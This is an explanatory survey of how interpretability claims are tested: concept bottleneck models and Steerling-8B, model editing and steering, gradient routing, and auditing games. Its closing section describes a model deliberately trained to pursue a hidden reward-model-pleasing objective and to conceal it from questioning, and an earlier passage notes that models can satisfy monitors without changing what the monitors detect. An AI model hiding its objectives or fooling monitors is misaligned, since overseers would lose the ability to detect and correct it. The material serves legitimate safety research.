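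Researchers could support a claim about a training method by writing down predictions from circuits in both the new model and its baseline, then testing all of them on the full models and reporting every failure. If the predictions for the new model were right more often, or equally accurate after less work, the training would have made the model easier to understand in a useful sense. Gao and colleagues' list circuit is one promising example of this, but it came from one of three tasks that they chose because the tasks seemed simple.

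## Models trained on labelled concepts

Researchers who prune a model down to a circuit still have to work out what its components mean. In a concept bottleneck, developers choose the meanings first and then train one layer of the model to match them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A bird classifier, for example, might first score concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", and then predict the species from those scores alone:

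image x → concept scores c = φ(x) → species y = ψ(c)

Every training image needs the correct species and a label for each concept. Training minimises two losses together:

loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss penalizes wrong species predictions, and the concept loss, weighted by λ, penalizes concept scores that differ from their labels. If ψ is linear, the total for each species is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so anyone can see how much "red wings" contributed to it.

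Suppose the "red wings" score agrees with human labels on 95% of new photographs. This mainly confirms that the training worked, as with a probe for a property that is already in the loss. The agreement doesn't show that the score contains only information about wings.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond what its name suggests. Suppose a bank's model has a concept called "employed", and it scores employed applicants from the north of a city at 0.96 and those from the south at 0.99. A reader sees "employed" in both cases, and the concept loss is tiny (−ln 0.96 ≈ 0.04 and −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01). But the next step might approve loans with probability

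1 / (1 + exp(−100(c − 0.975)))

Northern applicants then have an 18% chance of a loan and southern applicants an 82% chance. An explanation that attributes the decisions to the "employed" score would be numerically correct but would hide that the model discriminates by district.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can arise unintentionally. In one experiment, they trained detectors for two concepts, "this digit is a 4" and "this digit is a 5", and used the scores to predict whether other handwritten digits were odd or even. Neither concept applies to any of those other digits, so the concepts should be useless for this task. But the predictions were clearly better than guessing, because small differences in the detectors' confidence depended on the digit's shape.

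In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel matters, to see where bird classifiers found their concepts. The important pixels often did not correspond to the part of the bird that the concept described. Saliency maps do not always show what a network relies on, but this result has a plausible explanation. In the usual version of the bird dataset, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can get the wing colour right by recognising the species from its head.

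One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the bank example, both groups would then have a score of 1 and the leak would disappear. But the model also loses any useful information that the concepts do not cover, which often lowers its accuracy. The side channel in a hybrid design can carry this information instead, so less of it needs to pass through the concept scores, but the model may then rely on the side channel in place of the concepts. In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel. This limits duplication but does not guarantee that the concept scores are free of leaked information.

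### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has applied the idea to a much larger model, Steerling-8B. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The company has a commercial interest in the approach. In *Introducing Clarity* (2026), it presents a platform that runs on Steerling-8B and says the platform will show users which concepts drive the model's output.

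Adebayo's team at Guide Labs first had to label more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts. They used Mistral Small, another company's language model, to write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, used Mistral to name the rest and merged near-duplicates. Including short lists of extra labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, the library has 33,732 concepts, only 8 of which come from the alignment list.

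A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of training text. Mistral rated a sample of these labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage), and the average was 2.94. The concept loss therefore trains Steerling to reproduce labels that are typically only moderately relevant.

The concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output. It splits the final activations h into three parts:

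h = k̂ + û + ε

Each concept in the library has its own vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, weighted by the concepts' scores. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual ε is whatever is left, h − k̂ − û. Because the output layer is linear, the score (or logit) for each possible token y splits in the same way:

logit for y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

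where W_y holds the output weights for y. Users can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the logit.

Two additional losses shape this split. The reconstruction loss trains û to match the part that the correct labelled concepts don't account for, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss discourages û from overlapping with k̂.

The decomposition would be exact for any k̂ and û, even random numbers in an ordinary language model, because the residual makes up the difference. The value of Steerling's decomposition therefore depends on how little the residual contributes and whether the concepts match their names. It also covers only the last step of the computation, after 32 transformer layers have produced h. Adebayo's team does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

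The module also has about 135,000 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This is superposition by the definition used for the pentagon in the two-unit network, although the team says the design avoids it. Many combinations of concepts could add up to the same activations, and the training losses determine which one the model outputs. To keep the list manageable, the final version uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token.

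### Four interpretability scores

Adebayo's team measures interpretability with four scores, all on text held out from training or on the model's weights.

**Concept loss** measures whether the model detects the right concepts. During training, the model fills in masked tokens. For each concept c, it combines the scores at the masked tokens t of a passage into a probability that the concept appears somewhere:

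p_c = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k_c,t)

With y_c = 1 if the passage has the label and 0 if not, the score is the average over all concepts of

−[y_c ln p_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − p_c)]

Steerling's score is 0.002, where lower is better, but low values are easy to achieve because nearly all labels are 0. In the test of the labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, a detector that gave every concept the same probability on every passage would score about 0.0023. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a case where the concept is present than to one where it is absent.

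**Concept independence loss** measures the linear overlap between k̂ and û. The researchers subtract the average from each across M tokens, stack the results into matrices Φ and Ψ, and calculate

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and d is the number of dimensions. Zero means that no dimension of k̂ is linearly correlated with any dimension of û, although they could still depend on each other in other ways. The value is also sensitive to scale, since halving û cuts it to a quarter without separating anything.

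**Concept contribution** is the share of the output that comes from the concept module:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

Higher scores are better, but they count unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. If the labelled, unlabelled and residual terms are 1, 7.5 and 1.5, the score is 85%, although labelled concepts account for only 10%. Because the score uses absolute values, it can also be high when the concept terms cancel. With terms of +10, −10 and +1, the score is 95%, but the final logit equals the residual term.

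**Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's vector promotes words that fit the concept. The researchers find the tokens whose logits the vector raises most, and Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description. The score is the average rating across a random sample of concepts.

The first two scores are training losses, and the reconstruction loss pushes up the third. No pretraining loss directly targets the fourth, alignment, so it is the best evidence of the four. However, the team used alignment to choose training settings. In a test with a smaller model, they compared two schedules for feeding correct labels into the module and adopted the one that gave an alignment of about 3.7 rather than about 2.6. A later stage of Steerling's training also included a loss that rewards words typical of a concept when the researchers activate that concept,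 which is close to what the alignment score measures. Alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 during that stage, so the overlap may have had little effect.

The judge is less independent than it appears, because Mistral also wrote the tags and the concept names. A simple control would be to have the judge rate each list of tokens against the name of a different concept. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs gives readers a similar test as a game, matching five concepts to their tokens. If readers find the game easy, that is evidence that those lists are plausible, but not that they describe everything the concepts do in the model.

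### How the scores change with scale

Adebayo's team trained smaller models with the concept module, including diffusion models like Steerling and ordinary models that predict the next token. All four scores improved with compute in both families. For the diffusion models, each tenfold increase in compute raised concept contribution by about 0.07 and alignment by about 0.45 points. The team then used the small models to predict Steerling's scores, once from compute alone and once from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

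| Score | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

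Steerling's independence loss was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute, which the team emphasises, but much worse than the other prediction, 0.62. That prediction came from a fit that explained more of the variation among the small models. Instruction training then nearly doubled the loss.

Most of the compute range, which the team describes as three orders of magnitude, depends on one model, Steerling, trained with a somewhat different recipe. The target budgets for the small models with a concept module differ by a factor of only about 30, and Steerling used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets. The library was also the same size for every model. In the smallest, with a backbone of about 10 million parameters, the concept module made up 89% of the total. Part of the improvement with scale may come from the module taking up a smaller share of larger models.

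A more basic limitation is that nobody can calculate these scores for a model without a concept module. The experiments included matched models without one, which the team used to measure the loss in capability. They describe this loss as a small, fixed offset. That is the right kind of baseline, but the team had none for interpretability. The scores show that large concept models do better than small ones, but they don't show whether concept models are easier to understand than ordinary ones. To test that, researchers could fit the same labelled concepts to the ordinary model's activations after training and run the same tests on both models.

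None of the scores measures leakage either. As a partial safeguard, Steerling's training sometimes replaces the model's concept scores with the correct labels, which carry no extra information. The replacement rate fell from 100% to 50% during pretraining and then to zero in the next stage, because nobody can supply correct labels when the model is in use. Adebayo's team acknowledges that passing on the model's own scores lets the language-modelling loss push extra information into them, so that a "sports" concept, for example, also encodes gender. A researcher could test for this by training a probe on passages labelled "sports" to predict the athletes' gender from the sports score alone.

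### What the human raters judged

The team's human study was about the library. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that were most over-represented in passages with its label, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If a word makes up 0.1% of all text but 2% of the text labelled with the concept, its lift is 20.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts from across the library, without the concepts' names. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.5, with 55% at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from the concepts themselves. For 53% of the concepts, all the raters agreed on whether the words were coherent.

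In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The library (written by Mistral) | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

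In direct comparisons, raters preferred the library's name to a human one with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). Mistral had an advantage because it had 50 to 100 tags from the cluster when it wrote the name, while the annotators had only the word list. The wrong names scored much lower, so the raters were not approving every name that sounded sensible.

Adebayo's team says that the study validates the naming procedure, not every concept, and that some concepts need expertise the annotators may not have had. The annotators never saw the original passages. The 34 concepts in the second phase are about 0.1% of the library.

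The study did not use Steerling-8B. The names and word lists came from the labelling process, so the team could have run it before training the model. The results support the claim that the library's names describe patterns people can recognise in text, but they are not evidence about how the model represents or uses those concepts. The team argues that the study also supports the alignment score, but that score uses the model's own tokens instead of the word lists, and Mistral instead of the annotators. Asking the annotators to rate the model's tokens would have been a more direct test.

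### Measures as training targets

The general case against using a training target as evidence has four premises:

1. A score is useful evidence if models with a high score are more likely to be understandable than models with a low one.
2. The connection is imperfect, so some models could score well without being understandable.
3. Training on the score favours any change that raises it, whether or not the change makes the model easier to understand.
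4. Some changes that raise the score without improving understanding are at least as easy for training to find as those that do both.

If all four are true, a high score is weaker evidence that a model is understandable after training on the score than before. Suppose half of all models are understandable and, without such training, 90% of understandable models and 10% of the others get a high score. A high score then raises the probability that a model is understandable from 50% to 90%. If training on the score changes the two rates to 95% and 80%, a high score raises the probability only to 54%. Testing on new text does not solve this, because a model can learn a shortcut that works on new text too.

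The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on the score. For some scores, the easiest way to do well may be to become more understandable. That may not hold for the softmax linear unit, whose designers came to doubt that clean strong activations meant clean neurons in models built to have such activations. In a simpler case, Adebayo's team trained a smaller model without the residual, and its concept contribution rose to a perfect 1.0. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the model that kept the residual. The team rightly said that the perfect score was true by construction and did not show a better decomposition.

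Defenders of concept bottlenecks can reply that building in an exact decomposition is different from rewarding plausible explanations. Rewarding plausible explanations does not tie them to the model's computation, but in Steerling the concept vectors are part of the sum that produces the output. Removing one concept's contribution and leaving the other terms unchanged therefore changes the logit by exactly the stated amount. This is true whatever loss the model was trained with, so the second premise does not hold for this claim about the logit.

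A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training on labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable when the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the logits, which answers this objection. But that does not establish what a concept vector represents, because its meaning comes from training on labels and not from the architecture. Adebayo's team makes a similar distinction between causal faithfulness, which concerns a variable's effect on the output, and semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether its description is right. A leaky "sports" concept can affect the output even if "sports" does not describe it accurately.

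The second problem is usually harder for an auditor. If a concept called "deception" stays inactive, the auditor needs to know whether the model is being honest or is representing deception elsewhere, such as in the unlabelled concepts. Models can be trained to satisfy a monitor without changing what the monitor is meant to detect.

The most useful evidence comes from tests that training did not target. In one such test, Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the contribution score that the model relies mainly on the concept module. Removing the labelled and unlabelled concepts separately would be more informative, because it would show how much the model depends on concepts that people can name. Another test had a less favourable result. In a late pretraining checkpoint, about a third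 of the concepts tested stayed inactive even when the researchers tried to steer the model towards them.

There is little outside evaluation so far. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling-8B and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors despite near-perfect internal representations. Accurate concept detection should therefore not be treated as control. However, the paper describes Steerling's concept library as a curated medical atlas, although an automated process built it from general text and only about 8% of its concepts are medical. To evaluate the interpretability claims themselves, researchers without a stake in the model would need to choose their own concepts and test both Steerling and a matched model without the concept module.

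## Editing and steering the model

Researchers who understand what a part of a model does should be able to predict what happens when they change it. For example, strengthening a concept called "sports" should make the model write about sport without affecting its arithmetic. Some researchers test this by editing the weights, which changes the model permanently. Others steer the model by altering its activations while it runs, as Guide Labs did when it tried to activate Steerling-8B's concepts. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful change does not by itself show that the altered part is the mechanism the model normally uses.

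### Target effect, side effects and persistence

A thorough test measures how far the target behaviour changes, what else changes, and whether the effect survives rephrased prompts and further training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give formulas for most of this. They edited facts in a language model, for example by making it place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If p is the probability of "Sweden" before the edit and p* the probability after it, then

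rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

A rise from 2% to 90% scores 0.88/0.98, or 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects, for which the answer should stay the same:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

If the edit also raises "Sweden" from 2% to 30% for another Spanish university, this score is 1 − 0.28/0.98, or 0.71.

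These scores do not measure whether an edit lasts through further training. A model might stop giving dangerous instructions after an edit and start again after a little fine-tuning, in which case the edit only suppressed the ability. Researchers can check for this by retraining the edited model on relevant examples and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

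Hase and colleagues also tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to edit it. They located facts by causal tracing, which works as follows for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.1%.
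3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The layers that restore the most probability appear to carry the fact. An editing method called ROME changes the weights of one layer, chosen from average tracing results, by adding a simple (rank-one) matrix.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. Across the nine layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

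These figures are less striking than they look because ROME worked well at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others. But the team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

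An edit at one layer may override information that the model gathers at other layers. Tracing may therefore correctly identify the layer where the model carries a fact, but a successful edit at that layer does not confirm this, because an edit at another layer would probably have worked too.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads where a probe best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads improved the model's answers much more than adding it at random sets of 16 heads. This looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads handle truthfulness.

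The direction came from average activations, which may be a poor way to edit the random heads, so Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set. The random heads then often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without any restriction on heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each enough on their own, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

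The trained edits were less local than they sound, because each could change the model only through the selected heads but its strength could depend on every head in the same layer. The comparison between chosen and random heads is still fair, since this was true for both. It shows that an apparent advantage for one location can disappear when researchers put equal effort into editing the others.

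### Edits through a pathway the model does not use

An edit can also succeed by creating a route to the output that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in activations from a run where the input was 5, changing only one direction each time:

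| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch spreads the difference of 4 in h₁ equally over h₁ and h₂. This gives h₂ a value of 2, which it never has in normal use, and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same as for h₃, although the patch did not change h₃.

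Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between the names Mary and John. Using distributed alignment search, they trained a direction in one layer so that patching it would change the model's answer. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Patching the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%.

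A direction trained in the residual stream after the same layer behaved differently. Patching it cut the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model then favoured the wrong name, though less strongly than it had favoured the right one. Most of this effect remained after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a rank-one fact edit can work through a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that did not seem to store them.

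In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that the test also rejects h₃, the direction everyone accepts as genuine. Removing the part of h₃ that the output weights map to zero leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

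That calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and rescaling this one to length 1 gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test. The misleading direction then also passes, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would swap the directions' roles. The GPT-2 result is better evidence of a problem.

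The reply describes that result as weak too, because the patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a decision, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Whichever measure is better, the trained direction had an effect that the whole layer did not.

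In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain when patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts and each part is patched separately, the effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55 points, since 46.7 − 54.7 = −8.

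Training can favour directions that have exaggerated effects when patched. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction just before the output with the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Patching it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, the patch's effect came close to that target across fourteen models. A team that reports a large effect from a trained edit should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training.

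### Moving a computation to another prompt

A component that really carries an operation such as addition might be able to take it to a new prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Results for one model, Qwen, on adding and subtracting times show how the tests differ:

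| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the five selected heads | Log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of question |
| Decodability | Train a probe to recognise the kind of question | 77–91% accuracy across Qwen's question types |
| Repair | Restore the leading head's own activations at the prompt | Recovers 82% of the damage |
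| Transfer | Copy activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | Log-probability of the addition answer rises by 1.209 |

The control undermines the apparent success of the transfer. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338, so the patch must have carried something more general about the prompt than the instruction to add. Other controls used prompts with the same answer but different operations, or random changes of similar size.

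In Quirke's main results, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, but all eight failed the transfer test because their effects were close to zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than those of the controls. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

Quirke also tested whether the method could detect a portable computation. A direction already known to carry a task raised Qwen's success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do a different task. In a small model trained from three random seeds, an override worked in the one seed that had formed a suitable representation. It raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. The failures in the large models may mean either that the heads carry no portable operation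 or that this method cannot transfer one when the prompt instructs otherwise.

Passing the tests for necessity, decodability and repair did not predict success at transfer. The same experimental design could test a claim about a training method. If heads in the new model passed the transfer test and those in its matched baseline failed on the same prompts, the training would have made the heads' roles easier to reuse.

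### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Even a well-understood edit may be a poor way to control a model if a simple instruction works better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared edits with instructions on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, the model had to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero. The benchmark also measured how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

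| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a common fine-tuning method | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
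| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. A training method that raises probe accuracy might therefore not improve steering at all, so a team would have to measure both.

The SAE scores partly depend on how accurately the features were described. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions were often shallow. If a description is wrong, strengthening the feature will produce the wrong concept, even if the feature itself works well.

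Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They matched SAE features in the larger Gemma model to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. It still scored below prompting.

The LoRA result came from different concepts, and the ones tested with the new labels may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Easier concepts cannot fully explain the higher SAE scores, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept itself. Randomly chosen features with their old labels scored about as badly as before. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore have good evidence that the original benchmark understated what well-chosen SAE features can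 do, but weaker evidence that these features match fine-tuning.

Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. A prompt is still the better choice for someone who only wants more mentions of baseball. Steering may be useful despite its lower score where a prompt would not work, for instance when auditors are looking for hidden behaviour.

### Training a capability into a removable region

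The edits so far try to find a capability in a finished model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead decide during training where the model will learn it. Ordinary training can update every weight in response to every example. Gradient routing blocks some of these updates, depending on the example. If a is an activation and m is a mask, the layer passes on

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

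where stop(a) has the same value as a but sends no learning signal back. With m = 1 the earlier weights learn as usual, and with m = 0 they learn nothing through this activation. The output is a in both cases, so the mask changes only what the network learns, not what it computes on that example.

In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues used a network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second, then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. The new decoder could reconstruct 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Training a new decoder, like refitting the probes in Jiang's work, tests whether the information about 0–4 is absent from the second half.

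Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single entry in its residual stream. That entry came to represent related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California. They call the spread to related words absorption. Absorption could matter for safety because developers can rarely label every example of a dangerous subject.

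Their method for removing a capability has three steps:

1. **Expand:** add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route:** train the model from scratch, and on selected words from the unwanted subject reduce learning in the original parts of those layers, so that the extra neurons take it on.
3. **Ablate:** delete the extra neurons, then briefly fine-tune on other text to repair incidental damage.

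The main experiment used a small model trained on children's stories. It treated the fifth of the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland as unwanted data. The experiment measured whether the model did badly on these stories and well on the others, and whether retraining could easily restore the lost ability. The comparisons included a method that corrupts the relevant representations in an already trained model, and a model trained only on the data left after filtering.

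Filtering is the natural standard for removal, since a model cannot learn from stories it never sees. But when labels covered only some of the unwanted stories, gradient routing did better than filtering and the other methods tested. Filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training data, where any part of the model can learn from them, while routing can direct some of that learning into the neurons that the researchers later delete. Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to a model with 700 million parameters.

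A successor, selective gradient masking, passed similar tests on more realistic data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports removing one language from a model trained on artificial bilingual text, and knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For a given amount of removal, the method preserved more of the wanted ability than filtering or earlier versions of gradient routing did. The removal also withstood fine-tuning intended to restore the lost knowledge, unlike removal by unlearning methods applied after training. In the bilingual experiment, very little information from unlabelled examples leaked into the rest of the model. The method makes training less efficient.

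These experiments avoid the main weakness of the truthfulness edits because the researchers chose the region before training, instead of searching a finished model for a place where an edit works. An ordinary model may have no such region. Cloud and colleagues cite research in which pruned models quickly relearned the removed concept. But successful removal does not show how the deleted neurons worked, and the method covers only subjects that the developers thought to label.

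### Comparing edits in two models

Suppose a team edits a concept successfully in 90% of cases in a model trained with its new loss, and in 60% of cases in the baseline. The gap may only mean that the team worked harder on its own model. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of candidate locations, training examples and steering strengths, and compares success at the same level of side effects. Random locations need the same effort too, and may change the conclusion, as in this invented result:

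| Model | Success at the chosen location | Success at random locations |
|---|---|---|
| New loss | 90% | 40% |
| Baseline | 92% | 88% |

The new loss has made the edit's success depend on where the edit is applied, without making the concept easier to edit. That would support a claim that the new model keeps the concept in a particular place. A baseline of this kind is also useful when the edit relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), since partly random autoencoders have matched trained ones on a causal editing test.

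As with predictions from circuits, the team should write down the expected effects in advance and compare how often they occur in the two models. If a unit represents California, strengthening it should make "Sacramento" more likely without changing the probability of "Paris", and deleting it should harm answers about Los Angeles. An optimiser can reach its target through almost any part of a model, but there is no particular reason to expect these other effects unless it was trained to produce them.

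To support a claim about control, the team also needs a comparison method that doesn't use the baseline model's internals. Prompting is a fair comparison for steering a model's topic or style, but it is too weak for removing a dangerous capability, because a user who gets around the prompt can still use the capability. For removal, the team should instead compare the edited model with one trained on filtered data, and retrain both to see which recovers the capability sooner.

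## Success at finding hidden behaviours

Unlike researchers who edit a model to make a change they have already chosen, a safety auditor may know only that the model could have a fault. Auditing games recreate this situation. One team trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is examine the model and report what they find. The first team knows the flaw, so it can judge whether the report is right. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. A tool's uplift is the difference between investigators' success rates with and without it.

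Early tests of this kind planted flaws in image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on misleading cues. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing a cue to someone who did not know which one to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Sixteen methods for highlighting the important parts of an image often failed to identify the trigger, even in images that contained it.

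### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a much larger game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, whether or not the answers suited the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

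1. Train the model on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. Train it to act on these biases and to hide that it is doing so.
3. Train it to resist questions designed to draw out the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

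One way to find the objective was to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which had features that activated in connection with the objective even during innocuous conversations. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, which required no access to the model's internals. Training had taught the model to hide the objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. Even so, the user messages it wrote revealed the objective in only 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person worked in 11.4%.

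The game is good evidence that auditors benefit from more access, but it doesn't show that they need interpretability tools, because the three successful teams had training data as well as weights. Samuel Marks later wrote in a forum discussion that semantic search, which looks for passages in the training data by meaning, was a good baseline for the same game. The team had also trained the SAE on the invented documents, an advantage that an auditor might not have.

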